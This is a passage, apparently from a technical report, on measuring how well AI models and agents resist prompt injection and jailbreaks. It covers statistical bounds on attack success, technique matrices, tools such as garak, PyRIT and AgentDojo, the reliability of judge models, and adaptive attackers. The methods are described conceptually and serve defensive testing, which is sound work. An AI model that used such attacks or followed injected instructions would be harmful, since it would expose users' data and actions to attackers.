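The 95% confidence level applies to each cell separately. If all 408 cells had a true success rate of 26%, about 20 of them would still show no successes in ten tries. Combining the cells doesn't help much, because a low average can hide a weak cell. If the attacks fail in all 4,080 runs, the upper bound on the average success rate across the matrix is about 0.07%. But one cell at 26% and 407 at zero would average only 0.06%, and an attacker who found that one cell would succeed about one time in four.

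### What an attacker gains by trying again

If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Substituting the upper bound from *n* failed tests gives 1 − 0.05<sup>*k*/*n*</sup>, the highest chance of at least one success in *k* tries that is still consistent with the test results. The last column of this table assumes 100 tries.

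| Failed tests in a row | Upper bound on success per try | Upper bound on success within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 59 | 5% | 99% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

To keep the last figure down to 5%, the tester needs about 58 failed tests for every try the attacker may make. Few teams will run that many tests for every cell, so a clean matrix is usually much weaker evidence against a persistent attacker than against one who tries once.

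The formula also gives wrong answers when applied to a success rate averaged across scenarios. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, with an average of about 324 attempts for each of the 37 scenarios. Only 35% of the scenarios had at least one successful attempt, whereas about 80% would have if every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance. The successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, perhaps partly because participants focused on them. Testers should therefore apply the formula to each cell separately and then average the results.

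Even within a cell, tries may not be independent. If the model's settings make it give the same answer to the same text every time, 59 runs of that text amount to one try. Similar wordings cause a milder version of this problem. If a tester runs six wordings ten times each, and each wording either always works or never does, 60 failures provide no more evidence than six. The upper bound on the success rate is then 39%, not the 5% that 60 independent failures would give.

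Tries can also fail together for a reason unrelated to the model. If the mail system deletes the supplier's message as spam, the assistant never reads the attack, so the failures are good evidence only about the mail filter. To account for this, He and colleagues record how far each attack got: whether the agent retrieved the text, planned to act on it, called the tool and completed the action. In one of their illustrations, the agent retrieved planted text from a calendar in all four tests and went on to send mail in two. Recording the stages lets a tester separate attacks that the model resisted from those that never reached it.

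An attacker who learns from each failure breaks the assumption in a more dangerous way, because the chance of success can rise from one try to the next. A weak attacker's failures, however many, don't limit what a better one could do later. But outside the laboratory, each failed attempt is also a chance to be caught, as Damianakis and Psounis note. If the company blocks a sender after three suspicious messages, *k* is three for each account, and the attacker's total number of tries depends on how easy it is to open new accounts.

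### Techniques that the battery leaves out

These bounds apply only to tested cells. For a technique the battery omits, *n* is zero and the upper bound is 100%. If the target is weakest against the omitted technique's class, the battery also overstates worst-case survival.

For example, suppose the office assistant withstands structural spoofing in five of twelve scenarios and every other class in at least nine. A battery that includes structural spoofing gives a worst-case survival rate of 42% (5/12), while one without it gives at least 75% (9/12) for the same assistant. The NIST and OWASP lists show that this omission is realistic.

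Even the true minimum can be too optimistic, because different classes may break different scenarios. Suppose social engineering breaks three scenarios, including one that structural spoofing did not break. An attacker who can use both classes then breaks eight scenarios, and only a third survive.

Google's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Damianakis and Psounis cite from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), show how large the gap can be. On the same scenarios, the survival rate was 60% against a general attacker and 36% against turn injection (text that imitates turns in a conversation). So of every 60 scenarios that withstood the general attacker, at least 24 (40%) must have fallen to turn injection. Survival against an attacker who used both methods would be at most 36%.

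Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports a "significant leap" in robustness to prompt injection, as measured by the testing firm Gray Swan. This is compatible with the poor result for turn injection, because a model can improve greatly on its predecessor against a broad set of attacks and still be vulnerable to one technique in most scenarios.

A general attacker may neglect the most effective technique, so it is safer to run several attackers, each limited to one class of technique, and report the worst result as well as the average. Choquette-Choo, Nasr and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, take a step in this direction by testing Gemini with a suite of adaptive techniques. Separate attackers need more attempts, since six attackers with 150 attempts each make 900 per scenario.

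Omitting a technique can also affect the model itself if developers train it on the attacks the battery finds. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers added machine-generated attacks to a model's training, most of them close to one of two templates. Attacks from a family that the training didn't include then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. The increase is small and comes from a single experiment, but it suggests that training on a narrow set of attacks can make a model more vulnerable to others.

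### From Rainbow Teaming to ASPIRE

The practice of searching for an attack in every cell of a grid comes from jailbreak research. Earlier automated methods tended to produce many versions of the same attack. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives two reasons: a language model that generates attacks by brute force can settle on one kind of prompt, and most evolutionary methods search for a single best solution.

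*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that stores prompts in a grid called an archive. One axis is the risk category, such as violence or self-harm, and the other is the attack style, such as role play. *Reward-based Multi-turn LLM Jailbreak* (Soares, 2025) describes how the archive fills. In each round, a language model takes a prompt from the archive and changes both its risk category and its attack style. The target answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares that answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in the matching cell. If the new answer is more unsafe, the new prompt replaces the old one. Because a new prompt can replace only the one in its own cell, a very effective role-play attack can't displace a weaker attack of a different style.

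A single run can produce hundreds of attacks, but *Rainbow Teaming* acknowledges the method's limitations. It needs a great deal of computation, somebody has to fix the categories in advance, and the size of the grid limits the number of prompts. It is also less likely to find an attack for a specific purpose, such as a fake news article about a particular public figure. Any violent request counts towards a cell for violence, whereas an attack on the office assistant counts towards scenario 3 only if the assistant forwards a particular message. A full archive therefore shows that the model is vulnerable somewhere in each category, but not that an attacker can get any particular outcome.

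Ferret, which Pala and colleagues published the same year, changes the loop. According to Soares's summary, it discards any rewritten prompt that doesn't fit the intended risk category, then scores the rest and keeps the best. Without such a filter, a prompt about fraud might fill a cell meant for violence, making the grid look fuller than it is.

Later systems relaxed other restrictions. *RainbowPlus* (2025) lets each cell hold several prompts. It generates 20 variants in each round and keeps those that meet a minimum score and pass a diversity check. Soares adapted Ferret to multi-turn conversations and used categories of malicious code as the risks. In this version, a new prompt enters the archive only if it differs enough from those already there.

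By 2026 researchers had applied scenario-by-technique matrices to prompt injection. AutoPI tries every sub-technique in PIAtlas on each scenario. ASPIRE, by He and colleagues, adds a third axis, so each cell combines a consequence, an injection method and the environment in which the injected text appears. The system proposes new values for these axes as it gathers information about the target. It marks each combination as confirmed, partial, failed or untested, and the paper doesn't treat failed attempts as proof of security. The office assistant's testers could use the same four labels. If they leave both failed and untested cells blank, a reader can't tell which attacks the assistant resisted and which nobody tried.

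### What a full matrix can still miss

The choice of categories in a matrix affects the result. Suppose three techniques work against the office assistant, all of them kinds of structural spoofing. They make up 9% of the 34 techniques and cover one of the six classes, or 17%. If each belonged to a different class, they would still be 9% of the techniques but would cover 50% of the classes. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that another taxonomy would give different values, and that the denominator grows whenever somebody adds a technique to the catalogue.

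Variety could be measured without these categories, by how much the texts differ, but an attacking program can inflate that measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words. Fixed categories are harder to game this way. It is reasonable to choose the categories before testing, compare only results that use the same version of the catalogue, and report the scenario-level success rate alongside coverage, because changing the technique categories can't alter that rate as long as the attacks stay the same.

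Counting failed cells also treats every failure as equally important. Suppose one version of the assistant fails in 20 cells, all in scenario 6, where it recommends the wrong supplier. Another fails in two, both in scenario 5, where it pays the attacker's account. The first version fails in ten times as many cells, but the second is worse if the company considers a diverted payment 20 times as harmful as a bad recommendation.

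The weights should apply to scenarios, not cells, because an attacker needs only one working technique to divert the payment. A second technique gives the developers more to fix but adds little to the harm. If *w<sub>i</sub>* is the severity of scenario *i*, and *b<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the attacker breaks it and 0 otherwise, the weighted scenario-level rate is

Σ*w<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub>* / Σ*w<sub>i</sub>*.

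A team can also use severity to decide how many times to run each scenario's tests. If it runs each test 59 times for the three payment scenarios and ten times for the other nine, the 408-test plan takes 9,078 runs instead of 24,072. Google also evaluates the severity of jailbreaks as well as how well its models resist them. But weights are rough judgements, and a team under pressure to release could choose weights that make its results look better. Publishing the unweighted results as well makes this easier to detect.

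Single-technique cells also miss combined techniques, which attackers often use. This gap is most dangerous when a product has more than one defence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a text classifier checks the office assistant's mail before the model reads it. A forged tool result gets past the classifier 2% of the time and the model then follows it 50% of the time, for a success rate of 1%. A plain request in code gets past the classifier 80% of the time, but the model follows it only 1% of the time, for a success rate of 0.8%. A forged tool result in code gets past the classifier 80% of the time and the model follows it 40% of the time, for a success rate of 32%. If testers tried each of the first two techniques ten times, all twenty tries would fail about 83% of the time, so two clean cells could hide a serious weakness.

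Testing every pair of techniques in every scenario would take 6,732 cells, but combining classes would take only 384, fewer than the original 408. Nearly every injection uses instruction manipulation, so the tester can treat that class as always present and include or leave out each of the other five, which gives 32 combinations for each of the twelve scenarios. However, the results for each class would again depend on which technique the tester chooses to represent it. A mixed plan could start with single techniques and then combine those that got furthest, for example one that got past the classifier with one that got the model to comply.

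A matrix can also be full but shallow, with a single poor wording in each cell. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment on GPT-4o in which recasting one data leak raised its success rate from 0% to as much as 100%. Simple repetition doesn't justify testing fewer techniques more thoroughly, though, because each repetition adds less than the one before. Suppose only one of the 34 techniques works in a scenario, with a 10% chance per try, and the tester has 340 tries. Trying every technique ten times finds it with a probability of 65%. Choosing one technique from each class and trying each about 57 times finds it with a probability of only 18%, because the working technique usually isn't among those chosen. If the technique works 1% of the time, the probabilities are 10% and 8%.

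The comparison can change if later tries are better than earlier ones. An attacker who learns why a wording failed may get a useless technique to work, and ten separate tries could be too few for that. For each cell, testers should record how many wordings they used, how often they ran each one, and whether the attacker could revise them after a failure.

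## How automated suites send and score known attacks

Once a team has chosen its cells, software can send thousands of attacks overnight, collect the replies and report a success rate. Sending the attacks is fairly simple, but scoring them is harder because even a judge with a small error rate can mislabel so many failed attacks as successes that they outnumber the real ones.

### One run of a suite

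In scenario 11, an employee tries to get the office assistant to write a threat against a colleague. An automated test of this scenario takes seven steps.

1. Load the goal, which is a threatening letter to a colleague.
2. Insert the goal into a template, such as a story in which one character writes to another.
3. Transform the text if the test calls for it, for example by translating or encoding it.
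4. Send the text to the assistant, usually several times.
5. Collect each reply, together with any tool calls.
6. Have a judge mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
7. Record the text, the settings, the reply and the verdict, so that a person can check the verdict or rerun the attack.

For an indirect injection, the software plants the attack text in step 4 and then sends the user's ordinary request.

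Three open-source tools automate these steps: garak from NVIDIA, PyRIT from Microsoft, and promptfoo, which OpenAI's *Red teaming* guide recommends to developers. They divide the work similarly but use different names for the parts.

| Task | garak | PyRIT | promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the goal and the attack text | Probe | Dataset and attack | Plugin |
| Transform the text | Buff | Converter | Strategy |
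| Connect to the target | Generator | Target | Target |
| Judge the result | Detector | Scorer | Mainly a model grader |
| Keep the results | Report and log of hits | Memory (a database) | Report with severity and suggested fixes |

In garak, each probe comes with a list of suitable detectors, so a tester can scan a target without designing anything. The current version has more than 190 probes and collects five replies to each prompt by default. The probes have tags for catalogues such as OWASP's list, which lets a tester run only the prompt injection probes.

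PyRIT is more of a toolkit, with components that testers can combine. For instance, they can stack converters to rephrase a request and then put it in a Word document. Targets can include systems other than models. For an indirect injection, the first target can be a storage account that holds the planted text, and the second can be the model that later reads it.

Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes a process in which AI models write the attacks. A plugin generates attacks for one type of harm, and a strategy determines how to deliver them. If an attack fails, the software writes a follow-up based on the earlier attempts, and repeats this until the judge detects a vulnerability or the software reaches its attempt limit. The other two tools also go beyond fixed suites, since garak includes adaptive probes and PyRIT can run multi-turn attacks. A score from any of the three tools is therefore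 hard to interpret without knowing the configuration that produced it.

### HarmBench and AgentDojo

HarmBench is a 2024 benchmark for testing jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) describes its test set as 400 harmful requests, sorted by subject and type. Researchers can combine these requests with any attack method. A classifier built on Llama 2 then labels each reply according to whether the model complied.

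HarmBench's classifier is old, but researchers still use its requests. For example, *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) used 80 of them in November to test attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. HarmBench also includes 596 human-labelled replies, which are useful for testing judges.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests indirect prompt injection by pairing a user task, such as paying a bill, with an injection task, such as sending money to the attacker. The simulated environment contains mail, files and accounts, with placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write. The attack text fills a placeholder, and the agent then works on the user's task. Afterwards, one program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and another checks whether it completed the attacker's. Both can compare the state of the environment before and after the run, for example by looking for a new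 payment.

AgentDojo reports how often the agent completes user tasks with and without an attack, and how often the attack succeeds. All three figures are necessary because an agent that does nothing would resist every attack but complete no user tasks.

The first version had 629 pairs, and version 1.2.1 has 949. *SecOPD* (2026) breaks the 949 down into 560 in the office suite, 144 in banking, 140 in travel and 105 in Slack, a chat application. Each suite combines every user task with every injection task, so there is less variety than the total suggests. The office suite's 560 pairs come from 40 user tasks and 14 injection tasks, and the four suites together contain only 35 injection tasks. If a model learns to recognise one attacker goal in the office suite, the results of 40 pairs can change at once.

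Debenedetti and colleagues wanted researchers to add new attacks to AgentDojo rather than treat it as a fixed suite, because it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. But many researchers replay the attacks that come with it. *SecOPD*, from August 2026, still used the standard "important message" template for its AgentDojo results.

### What replay finds on recent models

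Old attack texts now rarely work on the strongest models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) sent each model about 50,000 attacks made from static templates that disguise a harmful request. Of these, 80 were confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Fable 5 (0.04%), although the study's adaptive attacks did far better. In the GPT-5.6 Sol tests, the four older attacks used for comparison either had little effect or never reached the model. OpenAI's filters blocked two of them, which fill a long prompt with examples of harmful answers.

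Results for published attacks as a whole are less clear. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, reports that its developers couldn't always reproduce published success rates. They suggest that newer models may be less susceptible, but also note that studies define success differently. By contrast, *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt published attacks from their papers and found that the strongest succeeded more than 90% of the time on up to eight of ten models.

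This may be partly because a published attack can be either a fixed text or a procedure that writes a new text for each request. Developers can train a model to refuse a particular text, but a procedure is harder to block.

Replaying old attack texts is still useful for three purposes. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, a guide for users of an agent-building toolkit, recommends the first, regression testing. But an attack that never worked reliably can fail a rerun by chance, so one failure proves little. If the attack used to succeed 10% of the time, it must fail 29 times in a row to show with 95% confidence that its success rate has fallen.

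Teams can also use a suite to compare versions of a product. The attacks, settings and judge must stay the same, or the score may change for reasons unrelated to the product. A team that adopts a better judge should therefore also use it to rescore the old version's stored replies.

Replay is also a cheap way to cover many kinds of attack. In *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), a scan using 25 of garak's attack categories, with up to 100 prompts each, cost about $15. At that price, a team can scan every new version. Any successes matter because an attacker can copy a public attack without skill.

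### Why scores go stale

Developers can train a model on a public attack or write a filter for it, which can improve the score without making the model better at resisting new wordings. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) replayed AgentDojo's standard attack against GPT-4o, and it succeeded 58% of the time. The rate fell to zero when they had a language model remove suspicious instructions from every tool result before the agent read it. They took this mainly as evidence that the benchmark's attacks were too weak, and called for stronger ones.

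A suite also becomes outdated when researchers discover attacks it doesn't contain. The garak developers respond by adding new probes, so the same target usually scores worse on a later version. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* warns that "No garak score is stable over time" and tells users to compare overall scores only from the same version and configuration.

Part of garak's grading is also relative. According to garak's *Calibration*, the tool compares a target with a group of recent models and reports how many standard deviations the target is above or below their average. Suppose a target resists 80% of attempts in one category. It scores +1 if the reference models average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, but −1 if a newer group averages 90% with the same standard deviation, even though the target hasn't changed.

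Benchmark developers can replace the attacks regularly. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) proposes doing this automatically by running attack methods on a set of development models, collecting the resulting prompts and selecting a new benchmark from them. Replacing the attacks keeps the test current, but scores from different years are no longer comparable. A team can keep one frozen set for comparisons and one private set that it renews to stay current.

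To check how stale the public attacks have become, the team writes a new text for each one, using the same technique for the same goal, and compares the success rates of the two sets. If the public texts succeed 1% of the time and the new ones 10%, the target has probably learned to resist the public wordings more than the techniques behind them.

### Keyword rules and state checks

All these scores depend on the judge, which can miss a successful attack or flag a failed one as a success. The judge's sensitivity, or recall, is the share of successful attacks it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of failed attacks it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged attacks that succeeded.

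Keyword rules are the simplest way to score responses. One garak detector looks for a marker that a well-known jailbreak tells the model to put at the start of its answer. If the model complies but omits the marker, the detector misses the successful attack. Other rules look for phrases such as "I cannot help" and treat their absence as success, so they count a refusal in unfamiliar words as a successful attack. These rules become outdated as models change how they refuse.

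To measure how much the choice of judge affects scores, Erez and colleagues scored the same model replies to garak's attacks twice, once with garak's default detectors, most of which use rules, and once with Grok-4.1 as the judge. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 attack categories, on more than half in six categories, and on 97% in one.

The researchers used GPT-5.2 as a reference to find out which judge was right. In the 22 disputed categories, the default detectors matched GPT-5.2 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 matched it 89% of the time. GPT-5.2 can also be wrong, but it agreed with one of the researchers on 93% of 200 replies. The default detectors were more accurate in four of the 22 categories, so replacing all of them isn't the best choice. The study used garak 0.13.2, and the current version is 0.18.0, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

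Garak's FAQ says that the tool's results do not have scientific validity and that scores from different probes aren't comparable. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, the developers now test some detectors, but not yet all, against labelled replies.

State checks, such as the outbox search in scenario 3, are more reliable when the harmful outcome is an action, because nothing the assistant says about its actions can change the result. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this method for AgentDojo partly because an injection that works on the agent might also work on a model that judges the transcript.

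A state check shows whether the attacker's action occurred, but not why an attack failed. *AutoDojo* (2026) found in preliminary tests that agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of AgentDojo's office cases. Many of those attacks may have failed because the agent couldn't do the work. One useful control, described in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), is to give the agent the attacker's task as if the user had requested it. If the agent can't do the task even then, a failed attack is not evidence that it resisted. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) adds checks for whether the model saw the planted text and whether a task counts as complete when the agent does nothing.

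The definition of success can also be too strict or too loose. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports AgentDojo results under two definitions. The strict one requires the attacker's goal to be completed with the right details, so an assistant that pays the attacker's account but enters the wrong amount would count as having resisted the attack. Agent Security Bench (ASB) uses a definition that is too loose. It counts any use of the attacker's tool as a success, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that several of these tools do nothing harmful.

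### How well model judges agree with people

Most suites use a language model to judge outcomes that a state check can't settle, such as the threatening letter in scenario 11. Promptfoo uses GPT-5 by default, according to its *How to red team LLM applications*, and lets users choose another model.

Studies that compare model judges with people report very different levels of agreement. In *RedDarwin* (2026), two people agreed with the judge on 95% and 96% of 100 replies. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two people agreed with the judge on 82.3% and 81.2% of 288 replies, but with each other on only 76.0%. The judge's average agreement with them could not have exceeded 88%, because when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, the judge can match only one of them.

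The choice of judge model also matters. *ATTCK-R* (2026) tested three judges on 279 conversations that two doctoral students had labelled. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, at 86%. The other two scored 66% and 62%. In that study the judge also gave the attacking program feedback during the conversation, so a poor judge could have weakened the attacks as well as misreported the results.

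A single agreement figure does not show which kind of error the judge makes. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports 86.7% agreement on 270 replies, with a "false positive rate" of 3.7% and a "false negative rate" of 9.6%. Both rates are shares of all 270 replies, and the underlying counts imply that the judge flagged about 13% of the harmless replies and missed about 13% of the harmful ones. A reader who took 3.7% as the share of harmless replies flagged would trust the judge's positive verdicts too much.

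Judges also differ in the kinds of errors they make. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), people checked two judges of agent attacks and agreed with 94% and 98% of their verdicts. Every error was a false alarm, meaning the judge reported a success when the harmful effect had not occurred. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a study of multi-turn jailbreaks, Llama Guard flagged many harmless answers, while a GPT judge had far fewer false alarms but agreed less well with people.

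*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar contrast on HarmBench's 596 labelled replies. HarmBench's own classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three small open models caught 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful replies. Gao didn't tune their instructions or test any leading commercial model, so the low scores show the risk of using an unchecked judge but not how well the best judges can perform.

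Gao also added a sentence of refusal before harmful replies that the judges had correctly flagged. This changed 39% to 88% of the three small models' verdicts, but only 0.4% of the classifier's. A model under attack may well apologise and then comply, so testers should check whether an opening refusal changes their judge's verdict. With access to the classifier's internal weights, Gao also found short strings of text that reversed 21 of 30 correct verdicts.

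Schwinn and colleagues report the worst results for automated judges. They attacked four open models and kept only the replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these replies and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its counts fit its other figures.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance.

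Model judges can still do better than a coin flip across a whole battery. Most attacks on a strong model end in a plain refusal, which is easy to score, and the study left out nearly all such replies. But the success rate depends on the flagged replies, which the judges scored badly.

### When most flagged successes are false

When few attacks succeed, most of the successes that even a fairly good judge reports can be false. Suppose a team makes 10,000 attempts and 2% succeed. A judge that catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures would report 180 real successes and 490 false ones.

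| | Attempts | Flagged as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 200 | 180 |
| Real failures | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 670 |

The team observes a success rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Only 180 of the 670 flagged attempts succeeded, so the judge's precision is about 27%.

If the team knows the judge's sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, it can estimate the true rate *p* from the observed rate *o*. The observed rate is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, which rearranges to

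*p* = (*o* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. The estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the team believed that rate was 4%, it would calculate a true rate of 3.1%, compared with 0.8% if it believed the rate was 6%. Measuring a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labelled failures.

Gao and Schwinn and colleagues recommend a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision. This works only if the precision was measured on data with a similar share of real successes. Gao's figures imply that 45% of the HarmBench replies were harmful and that the classifier flagged 16% of the harmless ones. If it made errors at the same rates in a battery where only 2% of attempts succeed, the measured success rate would be 17.6%. Multiplying by the precision of 0.835 would reduce this to 14.7%,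 still seven times the true rate. In practice, the classifier would probably flag plain refusals less often, but finding out how often requires labelling some of the battery's own replies.

False alarms distort scenario-level rates more, because one is enough to mark a scenario as broken. If a judge has a 5% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent, 59 failed attempts will produce at least one false alarm 95% of the time. A secure assistant could then appear vulnerable in nearly every scenario. Promptfoo's follow-up process ends when the judge detects a vulnerability, so a false alarm can also stop the search before it finds a real one. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

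Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. The study of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 counted a success only when at least four of five judges agreed. A single judge with a 5% false-alarm rate would have wrongly flagged about 2,500 of the 50,000 attempts on Fable 5, so the study needed a stricter rule to arrive at its count of 17 successes. If five such judges erred independently, four or more would raise a false alarm on the same attempt only about three times in 100,000. But Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of three judges was slightly less accurate than the best of the three alone (88.1% against 89.3%).

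### What people need to check

A garak run often produces tens of thousands of replies, according to garak's *Understanding detectors*. People can't read them all, so the flagged successes are the best place to start. In the example above, reading all 670 flagged replies at two minutes each would take about 22 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000 replies. This review would remove the 490 false alarms and leave a measured success rate of 1.8%, slightly below the true 2% because the judge missed 20 successes.

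A scenario-level rate takes less review, because a reviewer can stop reading a scenario's flagged replies after finding one real success. A scenario that depends on a model judge should not count as broken until a person has confirmed at least one success. A person should also confirm an attack before it becomes a regression test, since a false alarm would leave the developers trying to fix a fault that doesn't exist.

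Missed successes are harder to find. In the example, only 20 of the 9,330 unflagged attempts are successes, and a random sample of 300 would include none of them about half the time. Reviewers will probably find more by reading unflagged replies that aren't plain refusals, that two judges disagree on, or that come from the most harmful scenarios. They should still read a random sample, because these targeted replies alone can't be used to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

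Results from state checks need less review, but a person should look at cases where the agent did nothing useful and at actions that nearly met the definition of success, such as sending other mail to unknown addresses in scenario 3.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. In Gao's check of 80 replies that contained harmful content and had fooled the judges, an added refusal also misled a human reviewer twice. If the results will decide whether a product is released, two people should therefore label the replies separately, using written criteria, and settle their disagreements before anyone calculates a rate.

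## Experiments with automated attackers that adapt

Replaying known attacks mainly tests whether a target resists texts its developers may already have seen. Researchers use adaptive automated attackers to find out whether new texts would get through. In the largest published comparison, the best attacker broke eight times as many scenarios as a standard template, but nearly all of its successful attacks used the same two techniques.

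### One loop, three ways to learn from it

An adaptive attacker repeats four steps: propose an attack, run the target on it, judge the result and revise the attack. In scenario 3, the attacker might first put a plain request for the confidential mail in the supplier's message. If the assistant ignores it, the judge might report that the assistant treated the request as ordinary text from the supplier. The attacker would then revise the message to present forwarding the mail as a step in answering the supplier's question.

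*GPT-Red*, an OpenAI study (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), tested whether revising an attack works better than trying again. The same attacking model had the same number of tries in two set-ups, one where every try was independent and one where it received the result of each try before writing the next. It succeeded more often when it received the results, and this advantage grew with the number of tries.

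Adaptive attackers differ in what they carry over from one scenario to the next. In a search-based attack, a language model revises the attack until it succeeds or runs out of attempts, then usually starts afresh on the next scenario. AutoPI and Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) both work this way. TAP develops several versions of an attack in parallel and drops those that a judge model scores lowest. Search needs no preparation, but it can take hundreds of runs per scenario.

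Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe how two such attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, learn. The model writes a group of attacks for the same goal, and each attack earns a reward *r* of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The training program then calculates a score for each attack,

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − *μ*) / *σ*,

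where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Attacks with positive scores become more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If four of 16 attacks succeed, for example, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail, there is no difference to learn from, so an untrained attacker may make no progress against a robust target. CtH, the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* (2026), trains on a weak model first and then on more robust ones.

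*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, which leaves the attacking model unchanged and builds a library of written strategies. Each entry contains a template, examples and the conditions under which the strategy has failed. For a new scenario, a model picks up to three relevant entries, which the attacking model uses in its attempts (ten by default). Another model later updates the library from the results, adding an entry if a successful attack used a method not yet in the library.

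The library can help other attackers too. When Wang and colleagues gave it to an older search method that used Gemini 2.5 Flash to attack GPT-4o mini, the success rate across 21 scenarios rose from 14% to 52%. They estimated that querying the target models while building the library cost about $20, excluding the subscription for the attacking model. Reinforcement learning might need 10,000 queries, which can cost more than $100 for a target such as GPT-5.

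### AutoPI's sweep against trained attackers

In November 2026 Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with attackers of all three kinds. They mainly attacked Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, on AgentDojo's 949 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal. They tested two AutoPI strategies, both of which stop at the first success in each scenario.

The sweep strategy starts with AgentDojo's standard "important message" template. If this fails, AutoPI writes one attack for each of the 132 sub-techniques in its catalogue, starting mostly with those the researchers considered most likely to work. The attack-writing model sees the document where its text will appear, so it can match the style. If the whole sweep fails, AutoPI writes three revised versions of each attack, for a budget of 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts. The other strategy skips the sweep and revises only the standard template, up to 600 times.

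| Attacker | How it learns | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked (of 34) | Sub-techniques that worked (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard template, one attempt | Doesn't learn | 10.4% | 5 | 5 |
| AutoPI, sweep without revision | Doesn't revise | 24.4% | 26 | 54 |
| AutoPI, sweep with revision | Search | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| PIMiner | Strategy library | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| AutoPI, revised template | Search | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
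| CtH | Reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |

The success rates come from runs in which no attacker used more computation, including any training, than the full sweep. This limit allowed about 41 attempts per scenario for CtH and 32 for PIMiner. Their technique counts come from longer runs of up to 100 attempts, so their coverage would probably be lower under the same limit.

The full sweep succeeded with the most techniques but broke only about half as many scenarios as CtH. Much of CtH's lead comes from training, since it broke 42.6% of scenarios on its first attempt, almost as many as the sweep broke with up to 529 attempts.

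The two AutoPI strategies show the same trade-off without any difference in training. With 529 attempts each, template revision broke 67.0% of scenarios and the sweep broke 42.9%. Template revision found 20 techniques, all within the first 100 attempts, while the sweep found 24 in its first 100 and seven more after that. Running both strategies broke 70.6% of scenarios, only about 23 scenarios more than template revision alone, so the sweep mostly found other ways to break scenarios that template revision could already break.

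The success rates also depend on how familiar each attacker was with the test. PIMiner built its library on AgentDojo scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B itself, while CtH trained on a related benchmark against other models. AutoPI had no training, but its standard template was written for AgentDojo. The same template broke none of the 41 scenarios in IPI Arena, which were released from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. Revising it broke 12 scenarios within 529 attempts, compared with 14 for the sweep, 15 for CtH and 16 for PIMiner. Those differences are too small to rank the attackers, but the results suggest that template revision did well on AgentDojo because it started from a good text.

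All these results are for a model without added defences. For each AgentDojo scenario that AutoPI had broken, Damianakis and Psounis replayed one successful attack against the model with a defence added. On the 351 scenarios that all three tested defences supported, between 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks worked again. The attacker had no chance to adapt to the defences, so these figures are minimums. The defences also lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

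### Is AutoPI's wider coverage real?

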